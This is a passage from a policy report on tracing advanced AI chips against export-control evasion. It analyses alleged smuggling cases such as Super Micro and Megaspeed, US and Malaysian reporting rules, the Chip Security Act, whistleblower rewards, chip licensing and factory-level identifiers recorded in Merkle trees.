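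Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers in only one period, the roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the two-year total, went to China in that time.

#### What the log would have shown

The log would have had one entry for the move from the United States to Taiwan and another for the delivery to Company-1. On the prosecutors' account, the sender, receiver and place in both would have been true. The minimal entry has no field for the end user, so a log that used it would have been accurate up to this point. If the entry had included that field, Company-1 could have named a false end user, but prosecutors would then have had a signed false statement with a reliable date.

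Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the servers went straight to China instead. If so, the location in the delivery entry would also have been false.

The log would have had no entry for the shipments to China and would still have listed Company-1 as the holder of $2.5 billion worth of servers. An alert regulator might have wondered where the company was keeping them. Engadget identifies the company as OBON, of Bangkok, and reports that American officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases required. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

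Nvidia rejects this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and not a red flag, and that a young company can borrow against its servers to pay for a data centre. That is a reasonable explanation for buying servers before having anywhere to put them, but it becomes weaker the longer they stay in their boxes. A log would help distinguish such a company from one that diverts its chips, because it dates each delivery. A regulator could give buyers, say, six months from delivery to show that their servers are running.

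#### What the inspectors saw

Super Micro conducted an on-site audit in August 2025, and the US Department of Commerce inspected later. The preparations for the government visit took place in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Some of the dummies from the August audit appeared again when the Commerce Department visited. Before that visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers and their boxes. Engadget reports that the stickers came from genuine products, a detail missing from the prosecutors' announcement. Sun is also accused of making false statements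 to the Commerce Department officer.

An inspector at the warehouse would therefore have seen the manufacturer's boxes, machines of the right shape, and serial numbers. With the hypothetical log, the inspector could have looked up each number. If the stickers carried the numbers of the servers that Company-1 had bought, the log would have shown the right model, holder, and warehouse for each one, with a valid inclusion proof, which would have made the dummies more convincing.

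The vulnerable step is matching the serial number to the server. Cryptography ties the log entry to the serial number, but the serial number was only glued to the server. An inspector who didn't notice the staging would have signed a false entry saying that the servers were in the warehouse, even though nobody at the Commerce Department or on the audit team had lied. Prosecutors call the staging an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it convinced the officers.

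Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies, because they did not work. A cryptographic identity check would reveal more, because it verifies which specific chip is being inspected. Prosecutors could cite the camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages, neither of which depends on Company-1's records.

#### The state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering obstruction of justice and conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two.

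Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and has since left Super Micro's board. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), though this date is less well documented than the pleas. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

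### Megaspeed and the age of a count

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is different because nobody has established that it diverted any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an estimate by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linking the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. The US Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to Chinese companies. Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers that went to Malaysia then went elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

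Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) dates the statement to 23 December 2025, so it refers to inspections in the second half of that year. Nvidia also says that investigators "debunked" the allegations in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*.

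If the count was careful and all the chips were there, the log would have accurate inspection entries from 2025, and Megaspeed could fairly cite them as evidence that it had the chips on those days. The strength of that evidence depends on who did the counting and whether they tested the hardware or read the labels. Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed, and Huang has acknowledged an intimate relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, so the findings of BIS and the Malaysian ministry would carry more weight than Nvidia's. However, the public has those findings only in Megaspeed's description.

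To verify "every one", inspectors also need a list to count against. They can count every chip in a building and still miss the chips that never arrived there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia went to other countries without entering Singapore. Inspectors relying on a log that gave only the buyer's registered address would have gone to the wrong place. A log of deliveries would be a much better list, as long as the sellers reported every delivery.

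GZERO Media reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it had cut the company off. A no-sell list stops Nvidia's own sales, but other companies may still have stock to sell. Any chips that arrived after the inspections were not in the count. If the sellers had logged these sales, BIS could have seen Megaspeed's holdings grow despite the ban. Otherwise, comparing the log with customs records could have revealed the missing sales.

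Chips that the inspectors did count may have moved since. According to Tom's Hardware, the owner of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. Any Megaspeed servers in that space would have had to move or change hands, perhaps legally. Without new entries, the log would still list them at the old address, with an inspector's genuine signature from 2025.

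Megaspeed pledged in November 2026 to cooperate with the American authorities, and the United States later put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. The blacklisting is an administrative measure, not a court's finding that chips went to China.

### The cases compared

The second column assumes that the allegations are true, except for Megaspeed, where it gives only what the public record supports.

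| Case | Failure in an intact log | Evidence that exposed it or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled chips, December 2025 | Nobody enters the export (completeness) | Opening the boxes before export, or tracing the deposit to another company, could have exposed it |
| Taiwanese servers, August 2026 | The sale names a false end user (accuracy), and nobody enters the exports (completeness) | Customs officers stopped 56 servers; the site's electricity supply could have exposed the order before the sale |
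| Super Micro, March 2026 | The sale names a false end user (accuracy), nobody enters the shipments to China (completeness), and inspectors see substitutes (accuracy) | Prosecutors cite camera footage and messages; switching the servers on could have exposed the dummies |
| Megaspeed, under investigation | None established; the 2025 counts may be out of date (completeness, if chips moved without an entry) | Customs records and a new count against a full list of deliveries could settle it |

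## What makes a seller or buyer record a transfer

If prosecutors are right about the relabelled chips, the Taiwanese servers and the Super Micro servers, nobody who knew about the shipments to China had any reason to record them. A certificate authority could likewise issue a certificate for a website without submitting it to any log. Certificate Transparency deals with this problem in the browser rather than in the log.

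### Why authorities log their certificates

Before a browser shows a bank's website, it checks the certificate the site sends. Chrome, Safari and Firefox also look for signed timestamps from logs they recognise, as proof that somebody submitted the certificate to those logs. If the timestamps are missing, the visitor sees a warning instead of the page. A certificate authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but a certificate that the main browsers reject is of little use to a public website. Website owners therefore expect timestamps with the certificates they buy, and authorities have to supply them to keep their customers.

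The requirement covers only certificates from public authorities. A company can run its own authority for its internal websites and set its computers to accept that authority's certificates without any log.

Domain owners also have a reason to read the logs. A bank, for example, wants to find any certificate it didn't request before somebody uses it to impersonate the bank.

Neither condition holds for chips. An unlogged chip computes just as fast as a logged one, and no independent party checks the log each time somebody uses the chip. Chip sales also have no equivalent of the bank. In a secret sale, the seller gets its money and the buyer gets its chips, so both may prefer not to record it. The US government would object to the sale but doesn't know about it.

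A regulator therefore has to find other ways to deter companies from hiding transfers. Suppose distributor B can earn an extra $2 million by secretly selling servers to China, and would lose $20 million in fines and future business if caught. If B cares only about the average outcome, hiding the sales is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. The regulator can deter B by raising either that chance or the loss. A shell company with an empty bank account has almost nothing to lose, so even certain discovery may not deter it unless its owner can be arrested.

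### Countersignature by the receiver

If the sender and receiver submit their halves of an entry separately, the operator can notice when only one half arrives. Suppose server maker A delivers ten chips to B but doesn't report the transfer. B submits its half, and after a few days the operator asks A for the other half. If A reports and B doesn't, the operator asks B.

Honest companies have reasons to submit their halves of the record. Until the log has both halves, A remains the holder of record and has to answer for chips it no longer has. B wants proof that it bought the chips properly because it may need to resell them or borrow against them. A company that withholds its half is therefore relying on the other to be careless.

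Countersignature doesn't help when B and a buyer in Shenzhen agree to say nothing, since neither submits its half of the record. Silence is still risky for B, which remains the holder of record and would have to explain the missing chips if an inspector asked to see them. B can shift that risk by first making a recorded sale to its own shell company, D. The regulator could discourage this by keeping B jointly responsible for the chips for, say, a year after the sale, so that it matters to B whether D is a real business.

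A company that moves its own servers from one country to another has no counterparty. The log could require a signature from the freight company or the landlord of the data centre that the servers are leaving. The company pays both, but a smuggler would still have to deceive them or bring them into the scheme.

### Reporting duties in the American rule

Governments can also make it an offence not to record a transfer. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires several new records, but not a log of individual chips.

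According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies. A company applying for a licence tells BIS about a transfer before the chips move, earlier than a log entry signed on delivery would record it.

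In the five countries, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, the sender must report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review (2026) lists what the report must contain, which is fairly close to the minimal log entry:

| Minimal log entry | Monthly report to BIS |
|---|---|
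| Chip identifier | Product name, model code, export classification, computing performance and quantity |
| Sender and receiver | The parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents and any additional end users |
| Time | Transaction date |
| Declared place | Ultimate destination |
| Both parties' signatures | Not on the list; the sender files the report |

The list doesn't include serial numbers. BIS can learn that a company received 64 servers, but if one is later found in Shanghai, the report alone won't show that it belonged to that delivery. Reports can also come late, since a shipment on 1 December 2026 doesn't have to be reported until 4 January 2027, almost five weeks later. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks. The delay may matter less here because the exemption is for American-owned recipients, whose parent companies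 American courts can easily reach.

The rule doesn't cover every movement of chips. American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A company that moves its own servers from Penang to Johor and keeps using them as before has therefore not made an in-country transfer, although a log would need to record the move. The rule also doesn't cover sales within the United States, such as Hao Global's order from Lenovo.

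#### Customer checks for data centres

The rule also requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed used in export rules, and linked data centres are counted together. That is roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported by The Vanguard USA (2026), or about 94 servers with eight chips each.

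A licence requirement that depends on what a supplier knows can encourage the supplier not to ask questions. BIS has tried to prevent this by expecting suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before shipping. A supplier that ships without resolving the problem takes on legal risk, so a data centre that doesn't provide the information may lose its supply of chips.

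The duty continues after delivery. According to Katten, if a data centre later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, the change counts as a transfer that needs BIS's authorisation, even though no hardware has moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this in writing. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. A log meant to support this rule would need a new type of entry for changes of use.

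A smuggler who ships chips without a required licence is unlikely to report the transfer. Reporting duties mainly influence the companies around the smuggler, such as manufacturers and established data centres, which have assets and future business to protect. For foreign companies involved in evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions trade blacklisting and temporary export bans. These penalties would do little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear after one deal.

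### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

The American rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives their governments a reason to find out what their data centres contain. On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysian law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know the operators, major customers and locations. By then, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operations.

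This would be useful because the information would come from the importing country and could be compared with American export records. However, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the disclosure would cover only chips subject to American export controls and that the government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. The analyst Royce Tan called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

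Tan also pointed out that companies renting out data-centre space may know little about who ultimately uses the computers in it. Johari has described tenants who rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. If a tenant imports 500 chips and sends 400 of them abroad, a data centre that has to disclose only imports will still report 500. The law would need to cover departures as well, and preferably serial numbers, which the minister hasn't said it will include.

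Malaysia controls chips leaving the country separately, and in July 2025 it introduced additional requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An exporter can still avoid a truthful record by declaring the chips as something else, but risks customs officers opening the boxes. An importer can avoid the planned disclosures by keeping the chips in a warehouse, unless the law covers storage as well as data centres.

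### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. Its reporting duty has changed several times, which affects who has to report.

A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required anyone with an export licence to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. An exporter that never looked for such information would have had little to report.

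The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act addressed this weakness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the passage. The Commerce Department's final rule had to require a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The exporter would therefore have to report a missing confirmation even without evidence that somebody had moved the chip.

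Three months later, the duty had become optional in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill. The amendment says only that the final rule "may include" such a report, and it would let Commerce decide who has to file it. That choice matters because the holder of a smuggled chip has an incentive to call a missing reply a technical fault. If the chip's maker ran the checks and filed the reports, the holder could not prevent a report by keeping quiet.

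None of these versions requires an entry for every transfer. Huizenga's text comes closest. It also lets Commerce keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user, and require anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips to supply that information. Rehman argues that this record should be mandatory because it would help enforce the Act and could later help verify an international treaty.

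Commerce could also choose among security mechanisms, which differ a lot in their effect on unrecorded transfers. The options include periodic inspections, location checks over the internet, and signed statements from an American-owned or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. A company could sign a false statement as easily as a false log entry, although the text requires it to show that it has continuous and secure control of the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged staging of dummy servers before a government visit illustrates the problem.

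The Act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a buyer like Hao Global could hold chips without a security mechanism until it exported them. If it declared them as generic parts, nobody would check whether they had one. Breaking the Act's rules would carry the same penalties as other violations of American export-control law, which anyone who exports chips illegally already faces.

#### Progress through Congress

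Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the Super Micro indictment the week before had made the effort more urgent.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By November the Senate version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the version the House had passed had no comparable provisions. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval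 was needed agreed to include the Act in the final package, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At that point the Act was likely to become law, but the final text was not public and Congress had not passed the package.

Sources told Eastland that the chip bills had changed little. If the deadlines in Huizenga's text survive and the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue the final rule.

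The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

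### Rewards for people who report smuggling

A secret sale usually requires people besides the buyer and seller to repack the servers, prepare the shipping documents and move the money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, another American bill, would pay such people to report it.

Under the bill described in NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), BIS would set up a secure website for reports, and a credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. Whistleblowers whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The bill provides for confidentiality and forbids employers from dismissing, demoting or harassing people for reporting suspected violations. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026. A House committee had advanced its own version in April, but in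 late May the bill still needed House approval.

If BIS collected a $20 million fine, a whistleblower would receive between $2 million and $6 million, which is probably more than a warehouse worker could earn from keeping the secret. A diversion should also be more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is about 40 per cent for ten people and 79 per cent for thirty. The real chances are likely to be lower for a close group, because people who trust each other and share the profits don't decide independently.

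The whistleblower reward is paid out of money that BIS collects, so a person could become rich by exposing an established server maker but may get nothing for exposing a bankrupt shell company. An American ban on retaliation would also be hard to enforce for an employee in Shenzhen. A small group of relatives or business partners abroad can probably still keep a diversion secret with little extra effort, but a large company has to worry that any of its staff might report it.

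### Warranties, credit and partner status

Sellers could also reward buyers for registration. For example, Nvidia could offer repairs, software support and warranty cover only when the log lists the customer as the holder of record. The buyer would then have a reason to insist on an entry even without the threat of prosecution.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much the support is worth to the buyer. If a chip costs $30,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each of the next three years, a warranty that replaces it is worth about $4,500 on average. A Chinese buyer who can't get the chip lawfully might readily give that up, and might use an independent repair shop or buy a few spare chips instead. A large operator that depends on software updates and help from Nvidia's engineers would lose more.

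Lenders could ask for registration too. Katten advises lenders to check export compliance before they finance data centres and to list violations as events of default. A bank could go further and accept servers as collateral only if the log names the borrower as their holder. This would give start-ups that borrow against their chips a reason to register them, but it wouldn't affect buyers who pay cash.

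Partner status probably has the most influence over cloud companies, because they need new chips every year. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. It also now requires some customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. Nvidia could also make future deliveries depend on a complete record of earlier ones. For example, it could ask a buyer to account for a first batch of 64 servers before releasing a second.

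A company that hides a transfer would risk much more if it expects to buy from Nvidia for years than if it plans a single large purchase. An excluded company may also find other sellers, as Megaspeed reportedly did after Nvidia cut it off. Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it loses sales whenever it refuses a customer, so a regulator would need to check whether Nvidia applied the exclusion policy to its largest buyers.

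### Chips that need a licence to run

The closest equivalent to a browser rejecting an unlogged certificate is a chip that stops working without permission. In a design known as offline licensing, this would work as follows:

1. A licence issuer, such as Nvidia or a regulator, keeps a private signing key. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, contains the matching public key.
2. The holder of record asks for a licence for chip 0417.
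3. The issuer checks the log and signs a small file with the chip's identifier and an allowance, for example enough computing for 90 days.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until it has used up the allowance. It then stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

The holder can copy the file to the chip, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If somebody steals a chip on a random day and can't renew its licence, the chip will work for another 45 days on average. A shorter licence period would reduce this time, but the issuer's mistakes and server failures would interrupt honest users more often.

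Nvidia opposes any feature that would let someone disable its chips remotely. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. It argued that hackers could exploit such features and that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that would have let the government decipher calls. Nvidia also rejected a comparison some people had made between kill switches and the feature that finds a lost phone, because phone owners control that feature and can choose whether to use it.

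Supporters of offline licensing can answer that a licence doesn't have to involve a backdoor. The issuer could publish the design for experts to examine, and buyers would know about the restriction before they paid. Nobody would need a remote connection to the chip or access to the customer's data, because the chip only checks a signature on a file. The published design and advance notice answer the objection about secrecy well, and avoiding a remote connection removes one route for hackers.

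The objection about control remains partly unanswered. Whoever has the signing key can still disable a customer's chips by refusing to renew their licences, perhaps in a political dispute with the customer's government. Anyone who steals the key can issue licences to smugglers, and a firmware error could disable the chips of thousands of honest users at once. Foreign buyers may choose other chips to avoid these risks. In 2025, China's internet regulator was investigating Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down, although Nvidia denied that they had any such feature.

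Congress has so far avoided the question of whether to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict where a chip works. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require either. Most chips already in use would also need new firmware to support these features, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

Even under a well-made licensing system, B could leave a sale unrecorded. B could sell chip 0417 to a company in Shenzhen, remain its holder of record, request a new licence every 90 days, and email each one to the buyer. The chip would accept the licence because the signature and identifier are correct. The arrangement would burden both parties, since B would have to sign a false request for each renewal and the buyer would depend on B for as long as it used the chip. But to stop it, the issuer would need evidence of the chip's location before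 each renewal, which B's signature can't provide.

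## Identifying every chip at the factory

None of these incentives can guarantee that companies report every sale, but a regulator can manage with fewer reports if it has a complete list of the chips themselves. Nobody can tell how many transfers are missing from a log, because nobody knows how many took place. A factory makes a definite number of chips, though, and if each one is logged as it leaves the production line, it has a holder of record from then on. An inspector can then discover an unreported sale months later by asking the holder to produce the chip. If the holder can't, the inspector still won't know where the chip went, but will know which company has to account for it.

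The list works only if each chip has an identifier that stays with it through packaging, assembly, resale and repair.

### An identifier inside the chip

Each copy of the processor on a wafer is called a die. After the foundry finishes the wafer, and before the wafer is cut up, test equipment checks the dies electrically and can also write an electronic chip identifier (ECID) into each one. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting chips for traceability*, an ECID contains the production lot, the wafer number, the die's x and y position on the wafer, and the test program used. The engineering association IEEE standardised the general format in 2013, along with languages for programming and reading it (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017).

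The tester usually writes the identifier into fuses, tiny links that an electric current changes permanently. If an intact fuse stands for zero and a blown fuse for one, a smuggler can later change a zero to a one but not back. For example, 0101 could become 0111 but not 0011, because the second digit would have to return to zero. A smuggler can therefore spoil an identifier easily but would find it hard to turn it into another chip's. A designer can make the spoiling detectable by storing the number of zeros in a second set of fuses. Blowing fuses in the identifier lowers the real number of zeros, while blowing fuses in the second set can only raise the stored number, so the two will no longer match.

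Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that a forger who wanted to write any number they chose would have to strip off the chip's package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. Laboratories can look for signs of repackaging.

An inspector can read an ECID without opening the package. They switch the chip on and connect an adapter to its test port, which has four or five pins on the circuit board. Manufacturers often lock such ports on finished products, so the inspector may need Nvidia's help.

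However, an ECID is not secret, so anyone who has read it can build a device that returns the same number. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that identifiers can be duplicated unless they are unclonable. A dummy server could contain a cheap circuit that returns the ECID of chip 0417. To rule this out, the chip has to prove that it holds a secret key.

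Some designers use a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead of fuses, partly because the memories that store ECIDs are becoming less reliable in the most advanced chips. One kind of PUF uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears when a block of memory is switched on. The pattern depends on random differences between transistors, so nobody can choose it in advance. A factory using PUFs would have to measure each chip before adding it to the list.

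### Printed serial numbers

Nvidia also puts a serial number on a label. The label and a bar code are near the bracket on the card's rear plate (Nvidia, 2023). An inspector can read the label with a phone, even if the chip no longer works or is still in its box. But anyone can move a label, as two brokers allegedly did before the government inspection in the Super Micro case.

The serial number also identifies a board rather than a die. According to the manual for Nvidia's management software, several processors on one board may share a serial number. The software shows a unique identifier for each processor, but this identifier doesn't correspond to any printed label. The software can also read the board's serial number electronically, so an inspector can compare it with the label and catch a swapped sticker. However, the software runs on the holder's computer, so a dishonest holder could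 alter what appears on the screen.

Relabelling doesn't change the identifier inside the chip. If prosecutors are right about the December 2025 case, the "Sandkyan" labels hid the origin of the boards, but any ECIDs in the processors would have stayed the same. An officer who switched on a suspicious board and read its ECID could have traced the board to Lenovo's sale to Hao Global, if someone had recorded which dies were on which boards.

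### A commitment to the factory's records

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, probably already has an archive of the identifiers. Cankaya proposes that TSMC put them in a Merkle tree, with each chip's identifier as a leaf, and publish only the new root hash whenever it adds a batch. Competitors would learn neither the identifiers nor the size of the batch. If a dispute arose over a chip, TSMC could show an inspector its identifier and an inclusion proof.

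The proposal hides the number of entries, which Certificate Transparency includes in each tree head. Hiding the number protects a trade secret, but an inspector needs it to verify a consistency proof or to compare the list with total production. TSMC would therefore have to disclose it to the inspector in confidence.

The main purpose is to prevent later tampering by insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about a new manufacturing process. Cankaya argues that somebody with similar access could alter the production database to help smugglers. For example, an employee might delete the records of a group of chips so that investigators who later seized one would find no record of it. If TSMC had already published the root, the remaining records would no longer match it.

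Cankaya also wants TSMC to publish the hash soon. If the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, each might suspect the other of having pressured TSMC to change its records, and a hash published before the negotiations would be harder to dispute. Neither government would need to trust a list that the other had compiled.

The root protects only the records that were in the archive when TSMC computed it. If somebody had already left out 500 chips, the root would not reveal the omission. Cankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived", because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. This argument is good for chips that TSMC has already made but weaker for future batches, because once the list exists, anyone planning a secret data centre has a reason to keep chips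 off it. They may not need a secret production run, since an employee could record working dies as rejects and take them.

Cankaya infers from industry practice that the archive exists, and cites no confirmation from TSMC. He writes in one place that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood" and in another that it "most definitely" does. The inference is reasonable, since Semiconductor Engineering describes ECIDs as typical of digital chips. But if another company tests some of the wafers, that company may have part of the record.

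### Why each leaf needs a random salt

An ordinary hash hides a chip's identifier poorly because there are few enough possible identifiers for someone to try them all. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a product whose identifier uses 24 bits for the lot, six for the wafer and 16 for the position, which allows 2<sup>46</sup> combinations, or about 70 trillion. A good graphics card can compute roughly ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could try every combination in about two hours. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number that also consists of lot, wafer and position.

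Most of those combinations don't exist. If a lot has 25 wafers and each wafer has 60 dies, the lot has only 1,500 real identifiers. The card could then search all 16.8 million possible lot numbers in under three seconds.

This matters when TSMC gives out inclusion proofs. The first hash in a proof is often the leaf hash of the neighbouring chip, so a customer who received a proof for chip 0417 could work out the neighbouring chip's identifier. A competitor that collected enough proofs could see which positions on each wafer had produced saleable chips and estimate the yield (the share of dies that work), which chip companies guard closely. Cankaya would keep the leaves private, but that protects them only until TSMC gives out a proof.

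As with transfer entries, TSMC can solve the problem by hashing each identifier together with a random number, called a salt:

leaf hash = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ identifier)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and the zero is the byte that marks a leaf. With a 128-bit salt, a competitor who guessed the identifier would still have 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts to try. Every chip needs its own salt, because TSMC has to reveal the salt when it proves that a chip is on the list, and revealing a shared salt would expose all the other chips to guessing. TSMC also has to store the salts as carefully as the identifiers, since it can't prove an entry without both. An insider can't use the salt to disguise a change, because finding a different salt and identifier with the same hash is infeasible.

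### From the die to the server

Inspectors visit servers, and customs officers see boxes. To connect either to the factory's list, somebody has to record how the parts fit together.

| Part | Identifier | Link to record | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | ECID | Its lot, wafer and position | The tester skips the die or writes the wrong number |
| Packaged chip | Code on the package | The die or dies inside | The packaging firm uses the wrong wafer map, or a forger copies the code |
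| Attestation key | Public key and device identifier | The chip that holds the matching private key | A clerk attaches the key to another chip's record |
| Board | Printed serial number | The chips on the board | A repairer moves a chip to another board |
| Server | Chassis serial number | The boards inside | A technician replaces a board |

After the wafer test, the factory passes on a wafer map, which the packaging equipment uses to find the good dies. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* describes such maps as widely used. The packaging firm mounts each die on a small base called a substrate, which has its own printed code. Cameras scan this code at each stage, and the firm then marks the outside of the package and links that mark to the substrate. Onto Innovation points out that until a part has a physical marker, knowing its origin depends on accurate record-keeping. If the die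 has an ECID, the firm can check its records by reading the ECID again after packaging.

One package can contain several dies. Nvidia's B300, the chip in the Taiwanese case, has two large processor dies, so the list needs one entry per package, with both dies' ECIDs attached. A regulator who counted dies would expect twice as many chips as Nvidia could deliver.

The next step is to link each chip's ECID to the key it uses for attestation, in which the chip signs an answer to prove that it holds a secret key. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that Nvidia burns a private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. A verifier can look up the chip's certificate by its 64-bit Per Device Identifier. TSMC may have the ECIDs while Nvidia has the public keys, in which case the two companies would have to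 combine their records. The safest method is to read both from the chip in a single test session.

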